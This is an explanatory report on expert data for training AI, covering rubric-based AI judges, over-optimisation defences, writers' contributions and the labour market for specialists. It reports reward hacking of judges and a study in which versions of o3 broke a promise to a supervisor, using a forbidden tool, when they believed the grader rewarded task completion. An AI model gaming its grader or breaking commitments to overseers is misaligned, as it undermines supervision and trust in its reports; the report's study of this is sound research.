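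Four experts are too few to show how common this disagreement is, but a model trained against these judges would be rewarded for spelling out the obvious. AI judges can also miss more serious problems. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites CounselBench, a test on mental health questions, in which 2,000 expert evaluations showed that AI judges overrated models' answers and overlooked safety issues.

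### Learning to side with the grader

Training reinforces whatever scores well, so a model can learn to exploit a judge even if it has no representation of the judge. A capable model may also learn to work out what its grader rewards and do that, even if its users or developers want something else. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested for this second behaviour in versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training.

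They fine-tuned two copies of each version on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that would help it finish a coding task.

A late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time if it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% if it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. A similar trend appeared in trivial coding style choices, averaged over 14 tests. The grader's preferences gained influence during training, while the outcomes of conflicts between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed little.

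This was a single run of one family of models, mostly tested on short programming tasks, and the invented documents may have changed more than the intended beliefs. But if the pattern holds for judges that copy experts, a model might follow the doctor's standards only while it thinks something like the doctor is grading it, and tests that look like grading wouldn't reveal the problem.

### How well the defences work

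Using a stronger judge helps. In Mahmoud's medical experiment, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at 29.3% on HealthBench and then lost a quarter of its gain. The model trained with the strong judge reached 31.6% and was still improving when training ended. In Wang's experiment, the larger of two judges from the same family was harder to exploit. But stronger judges cost more, and they can't make up for an unbalanced rubric.

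Stopping training in time may be the most valuable defence. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter model with GPT-4o-mini as judge and had a stronger model grade it every 20 steps. On medical questions, the score given by the stronger model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger model's grade fell by more than 20 points from its peak.

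Yang and colleagues tried to prevent this by randomly leaving out 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step, so that the model couldn't rely on satisfying any one of them. This raised the average score over the last third of training from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. But the ordinary science run had peaked at 67.5%, so stopping it there would have helped more.

The difficulty is knowing when to stop. For their prompted judges, Ye and Benton spent about 100 expert grades on each check, and most of their expert budget went on these checks and on choosing between prompts. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no expert. The model writes answers with the rubric in front of it, and they measure how probable it would find the same answers without the rubric:

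$$\Delta = \text{mean}\big[\ln p(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}) - \ln p(\text{answer} \mid \text{question, rubric})\big]$$

averaged per token. The gap $\Delta$ is normally negative and moves towards zero as the model learns to do unprompted what the rubric asks for. With the weak judge, it stopped closing within 100 steps of when the stronger models' scores peaked. It can't detect a bad rubric, however, because it measures only how well the model has absorbed the rubric.

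Using several judges protects against each judge's quirks but not against a weakness they all share, such as the preference for structured reasoning. *HARVE* (2026) cites two studies of combined reward models, and the title of one states that such models "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

The evidence on penalties is mixed. The usual penalty, which discourages a model from moving too far from its original behaviour, didn't prevent over-optimisation in the experiments by Liu and colleagues. But *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that this penalty did curb exploitation of a small judge on school mathematics, and that a penalty favouring more stable solutions worked better.

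Other defences improve the grading. For questions about images, Yu and colleagues hid the image from the judge so that the judge couldn't work out the answer and credit a response that never gave it. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs flaws in rubrics before training starts, while *MetaRubric* (2026) revises them during training in response to the model's mistakes. *MetaRubric* aims, among other things, to stop rubrics from giving credit for empty assurances and generic safety advice.

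Ye and Benton's experiments most strongly support updating the judge with fresh expert feedback, but this isn't a permanent fix. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that repeated updates with human feedback slow over-optimisation, but each update helps less than the last.

Developers should also have experts compare whole answers without a rubric and without knowing which model wrote each one. If doctors compared 100 pairs of answers from before and after training and had no preference, the trained model would usually win between 40 and 60 times. A reversal as large as the one in Mahmoud's comparison, where the original model won 78% of the time, would be clear from 100 pairs, but a small decline would take many more to detect.

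## What do writers and domain specialists each contribute?

A domain specialist supplies the judgement, and a writer turns it into text that someone else can follow. Often someone also has to ask the specialist about whatever they left unsaid. One person can do all three jobs, as a doctor does when writing up a case alone, but each takes a different skill.

The best evidence about writers comes from fiction, where writers are the domain specialists. Professional writers' edits and finished books have each improved models' ability to write or judge prose. Training on a fiction expert's spoken reasoning has not yet shown a clear benefit.

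### Three jobs in one record

Suppose the doctor is talking about the man who falls, and a recorder picks up this:

> Eighty-three, AF, so you'd treat. But he did that thing with his arms, so, no. Six weeks.

A colleague who was in the room would understand, but a model has no way of knowing what the man did with his arms. A questioner would ask, and would also ask why it mattered. A writer could then produce this:

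> He is 83 and has atrial fibrillation, so at first I meant to prescribe the drug. Then he pushed himself out of the chair with both arms and still swayed. He could fall tonight and bleed into his head, so I'll wait six weeks and work on his balance first.

A writer working without the questioner has to guess what "that thing" was, and a good writer's guess will sound convincing. If there is no writer, the record stays in shorthand. The questioner and writer also need the specialist, because on their own they can produce clear and complete reasoning for the wrong decision. In the fiction-labelling projects that Zou and Xu describe, managers on loan from other departments set the rules. These managers had no experience of judging fiction, and typically assumed that a question such as what a character's true motive was had one correct answer.

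Writers can also do harm by condensing an expert's reasoning too much. To make the doctor sound professional, a writer might reduce the whole paragraph to "I deferred anticoagulation in view of the patient's frailty." A model trained on that sentence learns that frail patients should wait, but not what frailty looks like or that the doctor first meant to prescribe the drug. Strict length limits do similar damage. Zou and Xu mention that a 350-character cap on chapter outlines led annotators to squeeze several characters' actions into one sentence and drop the links between cause and effect.

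*Creative Quality Alignment* (Zou and Xu, 2026) suggests, but doesn't test, that models learn most from reasoning of the form "I first thought X, but given Y I chose Z", because it ties the decision to the fact that changed it. In mathematics, Du's team added phrases like "But wait..." to human solutions, and models learned no more from the edited solutions. A writer can therefore probably cut filler words like "um", but should keep abandoned plans and the reasons for abandoning them.

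At least one developer has sought unpolished material. In Columbia Journalism Review's *An AI company wanted to buy my reporting notes* (October 2026), a reporter described being approached by a "data procurement worker".

Specialists have trouble questioning themselves because the steps missing from their explanations are often ones they no longer notice taking. Writers are a more natural fit for the questioning, since journalists already interview people and write for a living. It would be useful to compare a model trained on a specialist's own write-ups with one trained on a journalist's accounts of the same decisions, but researchers don't seem to have tried this.

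### Learning from writers' edits

A fiction writer's expertise includes recognizing when a paragraph fails, much as a doctor's includes diagnosis. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2024), in *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, hired 18 professional writers to edit 1,057 paragraphs of fiction and creative non-fiction written by three language models. The writers made 8,035 edits, seven to eight per paragraph, using seven categories, including clichés and unnecessary exposition.

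One paragraph had a father and daughter dining "where the hum of conversation mingles with the clinking of chopsticks". The writer replaced this description with a plain mention of their regular dinner and had the daughter explain that these dinners began after her mother died. The writer was deciding what the scene was about as well as polishing the prose.

None of the three models wrote better than the others. When writers later compared versions, they tended to prefer writer-edited paragraphs, then model-edited ones, then the originals.

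Each edit also indicates a preference, because the writer presumably thinks the new version is better. The writers scored each paragraph from 1 to 10 before and after editing. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) trained reward models on 1,000 of these before-and-after pairs, from a set that had grown to 1,282.

One experiment tested whether professionals agreed with the best of these reward models. A fine-tuned model produced 20 edited versions of each of 100 AI drafts. Nine professional writers then ranked three texts per draft: the draft itself, a random edited version and the version with the highest reward. The average ranks were 2.26, 2.09 and 1.58, where 1 is best. The writers agreed with the reward model 66% of the time, and 72.2% when its scores differed by more than a point. When the scores were within half a point, an individual writer agreed only 55% of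 the time, so a small gain in score is weak evidence that a writer will prefer the text.

The original writers hadn't recorded why they made their edits, so two professionals supplied five sample explanations and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the rest in the same style. Adding the explanations to the training data raised one 70-billion-parameter judge's accuracy from 57.6% to 70.2%. A much smaller model of a different type reached 74.3% without explanations, so the improvement is only modest evidence that explanations help.

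### Do readers' votes measure craft?

Professional edits are slow to collect, but readers have already voted on millions of stories. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) contains 43,827 training pairs of stories from a Reddit forum where people write in response to prompts. In each pair, the story with more upvotes counts as the better one.

Raw vote counts favor older stories, which have had longer to collect votes, so the team used a pair only if the more popular story was also the newer one. They dropped stories with fewer than 10 upvotes and pairs with similar totals. The more popular stories also tended to be longer, so the team removed pairs until length did not predict which story was more popular.

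On 2,480 separate pairs, the best trained reward models agreed with the votes 78% of the time, compared with 73% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best ready-made judge tested. Training a model on explanations by GPT-4.1 to give reasons first lowered its accuracy to 72%.

The votes reflect something that models can learn, but not only craft. Fein and colleagues read 50 pairs and found that winners often had a surprising twist or joke, while clumsy grammar didn't generally distinguish the losers. One winner describes a singer bowing to thunderous applause, then reveals that she is in the shower. They acknowledge that votes also depend on timing, social dynamics and the author's reputation.

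The reward model's scores only weakly predicted which new stories people preferred. For each of 40 prompts, GPT-4o or GPT-4.1 wrote 64 stories, and crowd workers compared the highest-scoring story with the lowest-scoring one. They chose the highest-scoring story 56.4% of the time, a small lead for the top of 64 stories over the bottom.

Fein's team also tried their best model on the five tests that Chakrabarty's team had used, which allows a direct comparison of votes with edits:

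| What the judge compares | Trained on writers' edits | Trained on Reddit votes | AI-text detector | OpenAI's o3, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human and AI text | 99.8% | 50.2% | 100.0% | 67.7% |
| Long stories by people or AI | 80.6% | 47.2% | 72.6% | 85.4% |
| AI paragraphs and edited versions | 72.6% | 47.8% | 56.5% | 41.4% |
| Two passages by people | 67.3% | 66.8% | 47.3% | 67.5% |
| Chatbot answers, judged by the public | 51.0% | 53.8% | 48.4% | 59.6% |
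| Average | 74.3% | 53.1% | 65.0% | 64.3% |

On average, the model trained on 1,000 edited pairs scored far higher than the one trained on 43,827 pairs of votes. But the first row requires only recognizing AI text, which the detector does perfectly without judging quality. Without that row, the edit-trained model averages 68%. When both passages are by people, it does no better than the vote-trained model or o3. It seems to have learned mainly the typical faults of AI prose from the edits, which is useful for improving AI prose but is only part of literary judgement. The comparison is also a little unfair to the vote-trained model, which was trained on whole stories by people, while these tests mostly involve AI text.

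### Learning from finished books

In the newest study in this line, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) had 28 writers, nearly all from graduate creative writing programmes, compete with AI at imitating acclaimed authors such as Annie Ernaux. Writers and models received the same 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and a detailed summary of the passage to be written. The writers, who did not judge their own work, and 131 members of the public then judged pairs of passages without knowing which was AI.

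When the models had only this prompt, the experts preferred the AI passage in 17.3% of pairs, and the public preferred it in 56.0%. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. It learned to turn a summary of a passage back into the passage, and the training data included no reasoning about why the author wrote it that way. After fine-tuning, the experts preferred the AI passage in 62.2% of pairs, and the public preferred it in 68.9%.

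A model can therefore learn a great deal about style from finished work alone. This makes it more plausible that DeepWriter, the model trained on reconstructed plans, learned mainly from the stories themselves. But these passages were at most 450 words long, and the model was given a summary of what would happen in them. The human competitors were imitating someone else's voice, so the result doesn't show that AI can write better than Ernaux.

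How good a passage seems depends a lot on its content. In the 2025 work by Chakrabarty and colleagues, different models' passages had median scores between 4.8 and 6.6 when the prompt was about 30 words long. When the prompt had 150 to 200 words of detail, the newest models reached about 7 and creative writing students scored 8.6. These scores are only a rough guide because they came from a reward model trained to give award-winning authors full marks, but they fit the idea that a model writes better when someone else has decided what to say.

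In Chakrabarty and Dhillon's experiment, experts agreed with one another moderately to substantially (a kappa of 0.41 to 0.67 on writing quality, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), while lay judges hardly agreed at all (0.07 to 0.22). Lay judges mostly rewarded writing that was clear and easy to follow. One complained that the sentences were unbearably long in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who is known for long sentences. Experts more often discussed the narrator's voice, the characters' inner lives and particular images. Adding up many lay votes cancels out random disagreement, but the total still reflects lay readers' preference for clear, easy writing.

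The experts' verdicts were also open to question. After learning which passages they had chosen, one writer admitted to looking "primarily for just readability" and worried that they had passed over something more original. An expert's quick choices may not match the standard they would defend on reflection, and a model trained on those choices will learn to match the choices rather than the standard.

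### Training on a fiction expert's reasoning

*Creative Quality Alignment* comes closest to testing whether a fiction expert's reasoning improves a model. Zou and Xu had first tried ratings, using six broad qualities, each divided into two or three narrower ones, some of which were divided again. The annotators could tell that a paragraph failed as a whole but not which quality was responsible. Zou and Xu conclude that nobody should split such a judgement into parts. LMCA's raters, however, were able to give philosophical critiques seven separate scores, including one for the critique as a whole, which suggests that this conclusion is too strong.

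They then recorded about 100 pieces of reasoning using their dialogue method and fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on them, which took under six minutes. To test it, they used 20 questions that each offered a better and a worse option for the same point in a story. For each option they calculated $I$, which measures how strongly the context favours it, and compared the gap between the options before and after training:

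$$\Delta(\Delta I) = \left(I_{\text{better}} - I_{\text{worse}}\right)_{\text{after}} - \left(I_{\text{better}} - I_{\text{worse}}\right)_{\text{before}}$$

The gap grew from 14.37 to 23.94 (p = 0.041). It didn't grow on 20 factual questions, which the researchers take as a sign that the model had learned something specific to literature.

The evidence is weaker than that p-value suggests. Zou and Xu tested the model at seven stages of training and reported the stage with the lowest p-value as their main result. Only two of the seven were below 0.05. If the tests were independent, luck alone would produce at least one such result

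$$1 - 0.95^7 \approx 30\%$$

of the time. Successive stages of one model are far from independent, so the true figure is lower, but it is still more than 5%. They also used a one-sided test, which counts only improvements. And they didn't train a comparison model on ordinary fiction or on reasoning the expert had written alone, so even a real gain might not come from the dialogues.

For another test, they had planned to measure the probability the model assigned to the real continuations of published stories, arguing that a rise would mean it had become better at producing such prose. The probability fell instead, slightly more than it did for news and popular science. They now attribute this to a general narrowing of the model's output and say it doesn't affect the main result. But they also argue that a language model reads and writes with the same probabilities, so better judgement must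 bring better writing. By that argument, the fall should count against them. No person or judge model assessed anything the trained model wrote, so whether it writes better fiction is still unknown.

Zou and Xu think that judging fiction takes knowledge of craft, of how readers will react and of how the world works, such as how a survivor of domestic abuse would behave in public. They believe that public training data mostly covers craft, though they give no counts. A novelist may know less than a social worker about how a survivor would behave, so even a fiction dataset might need specialists from outside literature.

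### What the work is like

People who train models for a living say their tasks use their expertise to very different degrees. Gretel Kahn interviewed four freelance journalists for the Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* (2026). Darius Osborne checks AI-generated videos and prompts at Meta for visual errors and inappropriate content, and doesn't feel the job uses any journalism skills. Bisma Farooq anonymized images and flagged incorrect language for the training company Invisible Technologies. She found the work exhausting and has stopped taking assignments.

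Khaleda Khan's work during six months at xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, was much closer to journalism. She fixed transcripts and unnatural phrasing, traced how Grok had reached its answers, and corrected facts it had made up about subjects such as politics and crime. She described the job as being "an editor of a robot", although much of it was fact-checking rather than work on prose.

Bettina Blass spent a year and a half writing instructions for a German start-up's tool that turns press releases and police notices into news articles. She had to spell out things that every journalist knows, such as putting the most important facts first. In effect she was the specialist, the questioner and the writer. A rule for deciding which police notices deserve an article would be much harder to state than her easy rule about the order of facts.

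Nieman Lab reported in 2025 that journalists on Scale AI's platform Outlier were labelling data, drafting test prompts and grading answers for accuracy and grammar. *The write stuff* (George, 2024) describes writing for a model alongside novelists and academics, knowing that nobody outside the company will read the results.

Kahn's interviewees generally think that AI can't fully reproduce a journalist's creativity, judgement and human perspective, though none of them rejects AI outright. Farooq also felt that the work dulled her own creativity and thinking. Zou and Xu report a similar effect from industry accounts. After months of having work rejected and redoing it, some annotators could no longer tell when prose sounded like AI, and their own writing got worse. Zou and Xu give no figures, but if this is common, a developer that overworks its writers will also get worse data from them.

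Specialists in other fields often do the writing themselves. In Fast Company Middle East's *How human expertise is quietly powering AI*, the emergency physician Alice Chiao describes giving models questions that stumped her in practice, finding where they fail, and writing an ideal response. She might explain that a certain finding would have led her to rank one possible diagnosis higher. Mark Esposito, a Harvard economist, trained models to answer policy questions because he worried about officials acting on bad information. He is now chief economist at the training company Micro1.

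Chiao's corrections record a verdict and at least one reason for it. A questioner could also ask what would have made her rank the diagnosis even lower, or whether she would trust the same finding in an older patient. The industry's pace leaves little time for such questions. Invisible's chief executive says a client may want 50 specialists overnight and usable data within a week.

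## What limits the supply of expert data, and can anything replace it?

Expert data is scarce mainly because careful judgement takes time and few people can supply it to the same standard. Stronger models, real-world outcomes and skills learned from checkable tasks can replace some of it, but developers still need experts to find out how well the replacements work.

### What 100,000 ratings would take

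Rating a short argument for LMCA takes Cooper and colleagues 5 to 15 minutes. At ten minutes each, a person who supplied the 100,000 or so scores that Ye and Benton got from a language model would need

$$100{,}000 \times \tfrac{10}{60} \approx 16{,}700 \text{ hours}$$

or about eight working years of 2,000 hours. The time depends heavily on what the expert has to grade:

| Work to grade | Time for each grade | 100,000 grades | 10,000 grades |
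|---|---|---|---|
| Short argument, quickly | 5 minutes | 4 years | 5 months |
| Short argument, typically | 10 minutes | 8 years | 10 months |
| Short argument, slowly | 15 minutes | 12.5 years | 15 months |
| Professional document | 1 hour | 50 years | 5 years |

The last row is if anything too low, since comparing two pieces of work for GDPval took more than an hour.

At $100 an hour, the eight years of work would cost about $1.7 million, which a large AI company can easily afford. Ye and Benton achieved a tenfold saving for research plans by fine-tuning the judge. The same saving here would reduce the cost to about $170,000 and let one person finish the work in ten months. A hospital or an investment fund could then train a model on its best expert's standard instead of an average of a hundred people's. LMCA is much smaller, with 2,140 ratings that represent about 360 hours of work at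 ten minutes each.

For the largest training runs, the main obstacle is how fast experts can grade. DeepSeek's first run had 10,400 steps with 512 answers in each, and training couldn't move to the next step until all 512 had scores. If 512 experts working around the clock each took ten minutes to grade one answer per step, the grading alone would take 72 days.

### The market in late 2026

Several companies now recruit specialists for AI developers. The best known is Mercor, founded in 2023 to match technology companies with engineers overseas. In November 2026, its chief executive announced in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) that it had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, twice its valuation a year earlier. Handshake, which began by helping students find jobs, said in April that its revenue was running at more than $1 billion a year, according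 to Human Resources Director's *When the people training AI are training themselves out of a job* (2026). Meta invested more than $14 billion in another supplier, Scale AI, in 2025.

Figures for what the laboratories spend are rough. *How AI Labs Are Hiring People to Train Models* (Lu, 2025) cites an estimate from *Time* magazine of about $1 billion a year at each major laboratory.

Foody writes that Mercor's network contains more than five million experts. A New York Times story that appeared in The Star as *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors a total of more than $4 million a day. Those contractors are less than 1% of the network, so its size is a poor measure of how much expert work is available. Their pay averages about $133 a day each, or 80 minutes' work at $100 an hour. Most must therefore work part-time or earn much less than the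 advertised rates for specialists.

Those rates vary enormously. The first three below come from Bloomberg's reporting, which PYMNTS summarized in *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026):

| Work | Advertised pay per hour |
|---|---|
| Civil rights attorney | Up to $400 |
| Specialist in condensed matter physics | $170 |
| Software engineer | Up to $120 |
| Copywriter | From $45 |
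| Law, medicine and finance, typical rate by platform | $24 to $300 |

The last row comes from *The AI Training Rate Card*, which uses the job board AITraining.jobs' own data on roles open to US residents in early December 2026. Some of this gap must reflect differences in tasks and required qualifications. But with a twelvefold range, a high advertised rate is poor evidence that a whole profession is in short supply.

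The work is often insecure. The copywriting rate comes from *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is to teach AI to replace them", 2026), a feature on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. It describes the experience of Katya, a pseudonymous content marketer who had lost her work to AI. Mercor made her install monitoring software on her computer, then hired her to write questions, ideal answers and lists of criteria. The project stopped two days after she started, and a supervisor cancelled it a few days later. Mercor then offered her a job rating chatbot conversations. The induction call was on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes after she was due to sign the contract. She accepted and worked until she had to sleep.

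*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, lists low wages, unpaid training time and unclear standards for evaluating work among US data workers' complaints. Unclear standards also harm the data, because raters who don't know what the client wants will each guess differently, and their disagreements will look like differences of expert opinion.

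### Claims of scarcity from people who sell the cure

According to Foody, demand for specialized knowledge "compounds" as models improve. That may be true, but Mercor would benefit from customers believing it even if it were false. According to *Human Resources Director*, such companies need models to improve, to prove that their data works, but also to stay imperfect enough that customers keep buying.

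Mercor's most concrete evidence is *A benchmark map of the US economy*, which matches AI tests to a government list of occupations. The tests cover 208 of 923 occupations and 924 of 18,797 tasks. But Mercor counts only 29 tests. All are public, all test AI agents, and models haven't yet mastered any of them. An occupation can therefore appear uncovered because models already do well on its tests or because a laboratory keeps them private. The map shows a shortage of one kind of public test, but it doesn't measure how much expert data developers lack.

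### Limits that higher pay doesn't remove

For some requests, very few people in the world qualify. Mercor recently advertised for a physician who knows Rwanda's primary care system and a physicist specializing in general relativity. Formal qualifications aren't always enough. Thousands of people have philosophy degrees, but only six people rated critiques for the first version of LMCA.

The people with the best judgement tend to have plenty of other work. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes the workforce as laid-off professionals, underemployed writers, full-time workers with side jobs and recent graduates with advanced degrees. Many may be excellent, but a surgeon with a full operating list or a partner running a large lawsuit is less likely to be among them. The recent graduates have also had little time to see how their decisions turn out.

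Confidentiality rules out much of the most useful material. The doctor can't send a company the man's medical file without permission, and a lawyer can't hand over a client's secrets. Experts can invent similar cases, but an invented patient has only the details the expert thought to include. If the doctor had invented the man who falls, the doctor might not have thought to mention that he pushed himself out of a chair with both arms.

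Paying per rating can also reward speed over care. At $20 per rating, a doctor who spends ten minutes on each would earn $120 an hour, and one who spends five minutes would earn $240. Time limits have a similar effect on hourly workers. One contractor who rated Google's AI products told The Guardian that her limit fell from 30 minutes to 15, in which she had to read, fact-check and rate about 500 words. LMCA's raters can spend 15 minutes on a short argument without checking any facts.

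Workers can meet such a limit quickly by having a chatbot do the task. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West had workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk summarize research abstracts, and estimated from their keystrokes and text that 33% to 46% used a language model. A follow-up, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (2023), estimated about 30%. Asking workers not to use one and making it harder, for example by disabling copy and paste, roughly halved that share. These were crowd workers doing a dull task, and a well-paid physician may behave differently. But chatbots have become far better since 2023, so the temptation to use them has grown.

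Ordinary quality checks can miss answers that experts got from a chatbot. If two doctors paste the same case into the same chatbot, their answers will agree closely. A developer who uses agreement as a sign of quality will trust those answers most, even though they reflect the chatbot's judgement instead of the human judgement the developer paid for.

Finally, some people don't want to train their replacement. In *Should an AI Hater Take Cash from an AI Firm?* (2026), the science writer John Horgan called an invitation from Mercor a moral dilemma. Carolina Perez Sands, a speech and language pathologist, trained models in Portuguese and creative writing for Mercor. She came to feel she was making AI "more of a monster", and now works in sales.

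### When the model is usually right

Perez Sands also found that within about a week the model no longer needed her corrections. This happens to more experts as models improve, because mistakes become harder to find and the expert's own errors matter more.

Suppose an expert catches 80% of a model's wrong answers, but also objects to 5% of its right ones. If the model's error rate is $e$, the share of the expert's objections that are justified is

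$$\frac{0.8e}{0.8e + 0.05(1-e)}$$

At ten minutes per answer, the invented expert's usefulness falls quickly:

| Model's error rate | Expert's time for each error caught | Objections that are justified |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 hour | 80% |
| 5% | 4 hours | 46% |
| 2% | 10 hours | 25% |

In the last row, a developer who trained the model on every objection would mostly teach it the expert's mistakes. Sending experts only the contested cases saves time, and a second look removes some bad objections, as it did for Cooper. But the developer eventually needs better experts or much longer deliberation. Medicine may be approaching this point for written advice, since physicians on OpenAI's panel already preferred a model's answers to other physicians' answers.

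### Does skill at mathematics carry over?

If models that learn to reason about mathematics and code also reason better about everything else, developers will need fewer experts. Todd (2026), in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, argues that this transfer is already happening. In his view, how easily a task can be checked is a matter of degree, and the standard training methods still work on tasks that are harder to check but take longer. He thinks research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average, though probably still fast.

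Controlled experiments give this partial support. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 reasoning models and found that most of those that did well at mathematics hadn't improved much elsewhere. They then trained copies of one 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics alone. The copies trained with reinforcement learning also improved in other subjects, while those trained with supervised fine-tuning often lost general skills. This suggests that the training method matters as much as the subject. But most of the tests outside mathematics, such as coding and science questions, also had checkable answers, so they don't show whether the gains extend to legal advice or fiction.

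LMCA is a more relevant comparison, though a less controlled one. In the 2025 tests, generally better models were also better at judging arguments, but letting them reason first usually didn't help. A typical mistake was to reach the wrong conclusion without much thought. Worked examples made the model reason more thoroughly and avoid some of these mistakes. By 2026, though, Claude Opus 4.8 made noticeably more errors when it couldn't reason before rating. Reasoning learned from checkable tasks may have begun to help with judging arguments, but Anthropic could also have trained the newer model on this kind of work.

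General ability doesn't fully determine how well a model scores on conceptual reasoning. In August 2026, Cooper and colleagues combined LMCA and two other tests into the Conceptual Reasoning Index. Claude Opus 5 came first with 73.6 out of 100, ahead of Claude Fable 5, even though Fable 5 was Anthropic's best model on many other tests. The comparison is imperfect because Fable 5 refused some questions, and the team used Opus 5's answers for those.

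One of the other tests has 407 multiple-choice questions on decision theory, including how to act when someone has accurately predicted your choice. Fable 5 got 98% of them right. Models have thus nearly mastered the part of a conceptual subject that an expert could turn into questions with definite answers, while even the best are still well below the ceiling at rating open-ended arguments. The decision theory questions may simply be easier, but this gap is also what one would expect if skill carries over more readily to questions with clear answers.

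In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI finds that AI progress has sped up on three measures, mostly in programming and mathematics, and warns that tasks whose answers are harder to check may not have sped up as much. It finds no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a machine-learning test that models take without external tools. This may be because recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on that set-up, but the comparison has only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

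### Stronger models and consistency checks

A stronger model can grade 100,000 answers far faster than any panel of experts. This works for training a small model, as Ye and Benton did, but a company training the world's best model has no stronger model to use as a grader.

Models can also extend a small amount of expert work to new cases. Suppose LMCA contains three critiques of an argument, with expert ratings. Cooper's team has one model write a fourth critique and another rate it, using the rubric and the three rated critiques as examples. They report that these ratings are fairly accurate. The experts decide what counts as a good objection to the argument, and the model applies their standard to new objections. It is less clear how accurate the ratings are when the new critique makes a point unlike any of the three.

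Some mistakes can be detected without an expert or a stronger model. In ACCoRD, the index's remaining test, a model answers related questions and a program checks whether the answers can all be true. For example, the chance that a man will fall and hit his head can't be higher than the chance that he will fall. If a model gives 20% for falling and hitting his head but 15% for falling, at least one answer is wrong, and the program can detect the contradiction without identifying the wrong answer. Models wrote close to 14,000 such constraints, and the researchers checked and approved 567.

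Checking for consistency does help verify answers to conceptual questions, but it is a weak test. A model that answers 50% to both questions about the man passes, even though its answers give the doctor no useful information. If developers rewarded consistency, a model could learn to give answers that are consistent but wrong.

### Waiting to see what happens

Real outcomes don't depend on anyone's opinion, and hospitals, courts and markets produce them constantly. The trouble is how little each one shows. In the earlier example, the blood thinner cut the yearly risk of a stroke from 5% to 2%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance, researchers would need about

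$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.05 \times 0.95 + 0.02 \times 0.98)}{(0.05-0.02)^2} \approx 585$$

patients with the drug and as many without it, followed for a year. After nearly 1,200 patients, they would know the average effect on strokes. They still wouldn't know whether it was right for a man who falls this often and fears a stroke most.

Old records avoid the wait, but they can mislead because doctors tend to give the drug to steadier patients, who would have fewer bleeds in the head anyway. A model trained on these records could overestimate the drug's safety and recommend it to the patients doctors had kept off it. Researchers can avoid this by assigning treatment at random, but a law firm can't randomly assign its clients to settle or go to trial.

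Outcomes are most useful when there are many similar cases and people already record the results. Journal tiers and citation counts are examples, though they measure quality imperfectly.

### Will the shortage last?

In November 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported that models are getting better both at coding and at tasks that are hard to score (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review, reports weaker results on two such tasks. METR's staff found none of the new AI evaluations designed by models useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at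 designing evaluations, while models of a year earlier were "clearly below" it.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Todd replies to such arguments that AI can be worse at a task without improving slowly at it. He estimates that AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are harder to check.

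Both could be right. Suppose AI ability doubles every year in both checkable and open-ended work, with open-ended work two years behind. If ability in checkable work is 4 on some scale today, ability in open-ended work is 1. A year later they are 8 and 2. The gap has doubled from 3 to 6, but open-ended work is still two years behind. The important question for expert data is whether the delay is growing, and nobody has a common scale on which to measure it. METR measures coding ability by how long a task takes a skilled person, which is much harder to apply when people dispute whether the task was a success. Matt Putz, who worked on the METR study, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

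Conceptual reasoning is one of the few areas with a consistent measure across generations of models. Scores on Cooper's index have risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024, with no sign of levelling off. This counts against the idea that models improve only where a program can check the answer. But it doesn't show that open-ended work is improving as fast as coding, because the index includes the two tests that a program can score, and points on a scale capped at 100 aren't comparable with the length of a coding task.

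The team loosely estimated in August that models would start to reach LMCA's ceiling in about a year. A model at that ceiling agrees with the experts about as well as their noisy ratings allow, so LMCA can't show whether a newer model is better. Measuring further progress would require more careful ratings, such as those from the slow group discussions. A developer might then need far fewer ratings for training, but each rating for testing would cost more.

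Better general reasoning also can't supply knowledge that exists only inside one organization. Foody distinguishes knowing how to do a task from knowing how a particular company does it. Mercor sells help with both, but the distinction is sound. A model that reasons well about strokes and bleeds still can't work out that this hospital's balance clinic has a four-month waiting list. It therefore can't tell that a plan to reconsider the drug in six weeks would bring the man back before anyone had treated his balance.
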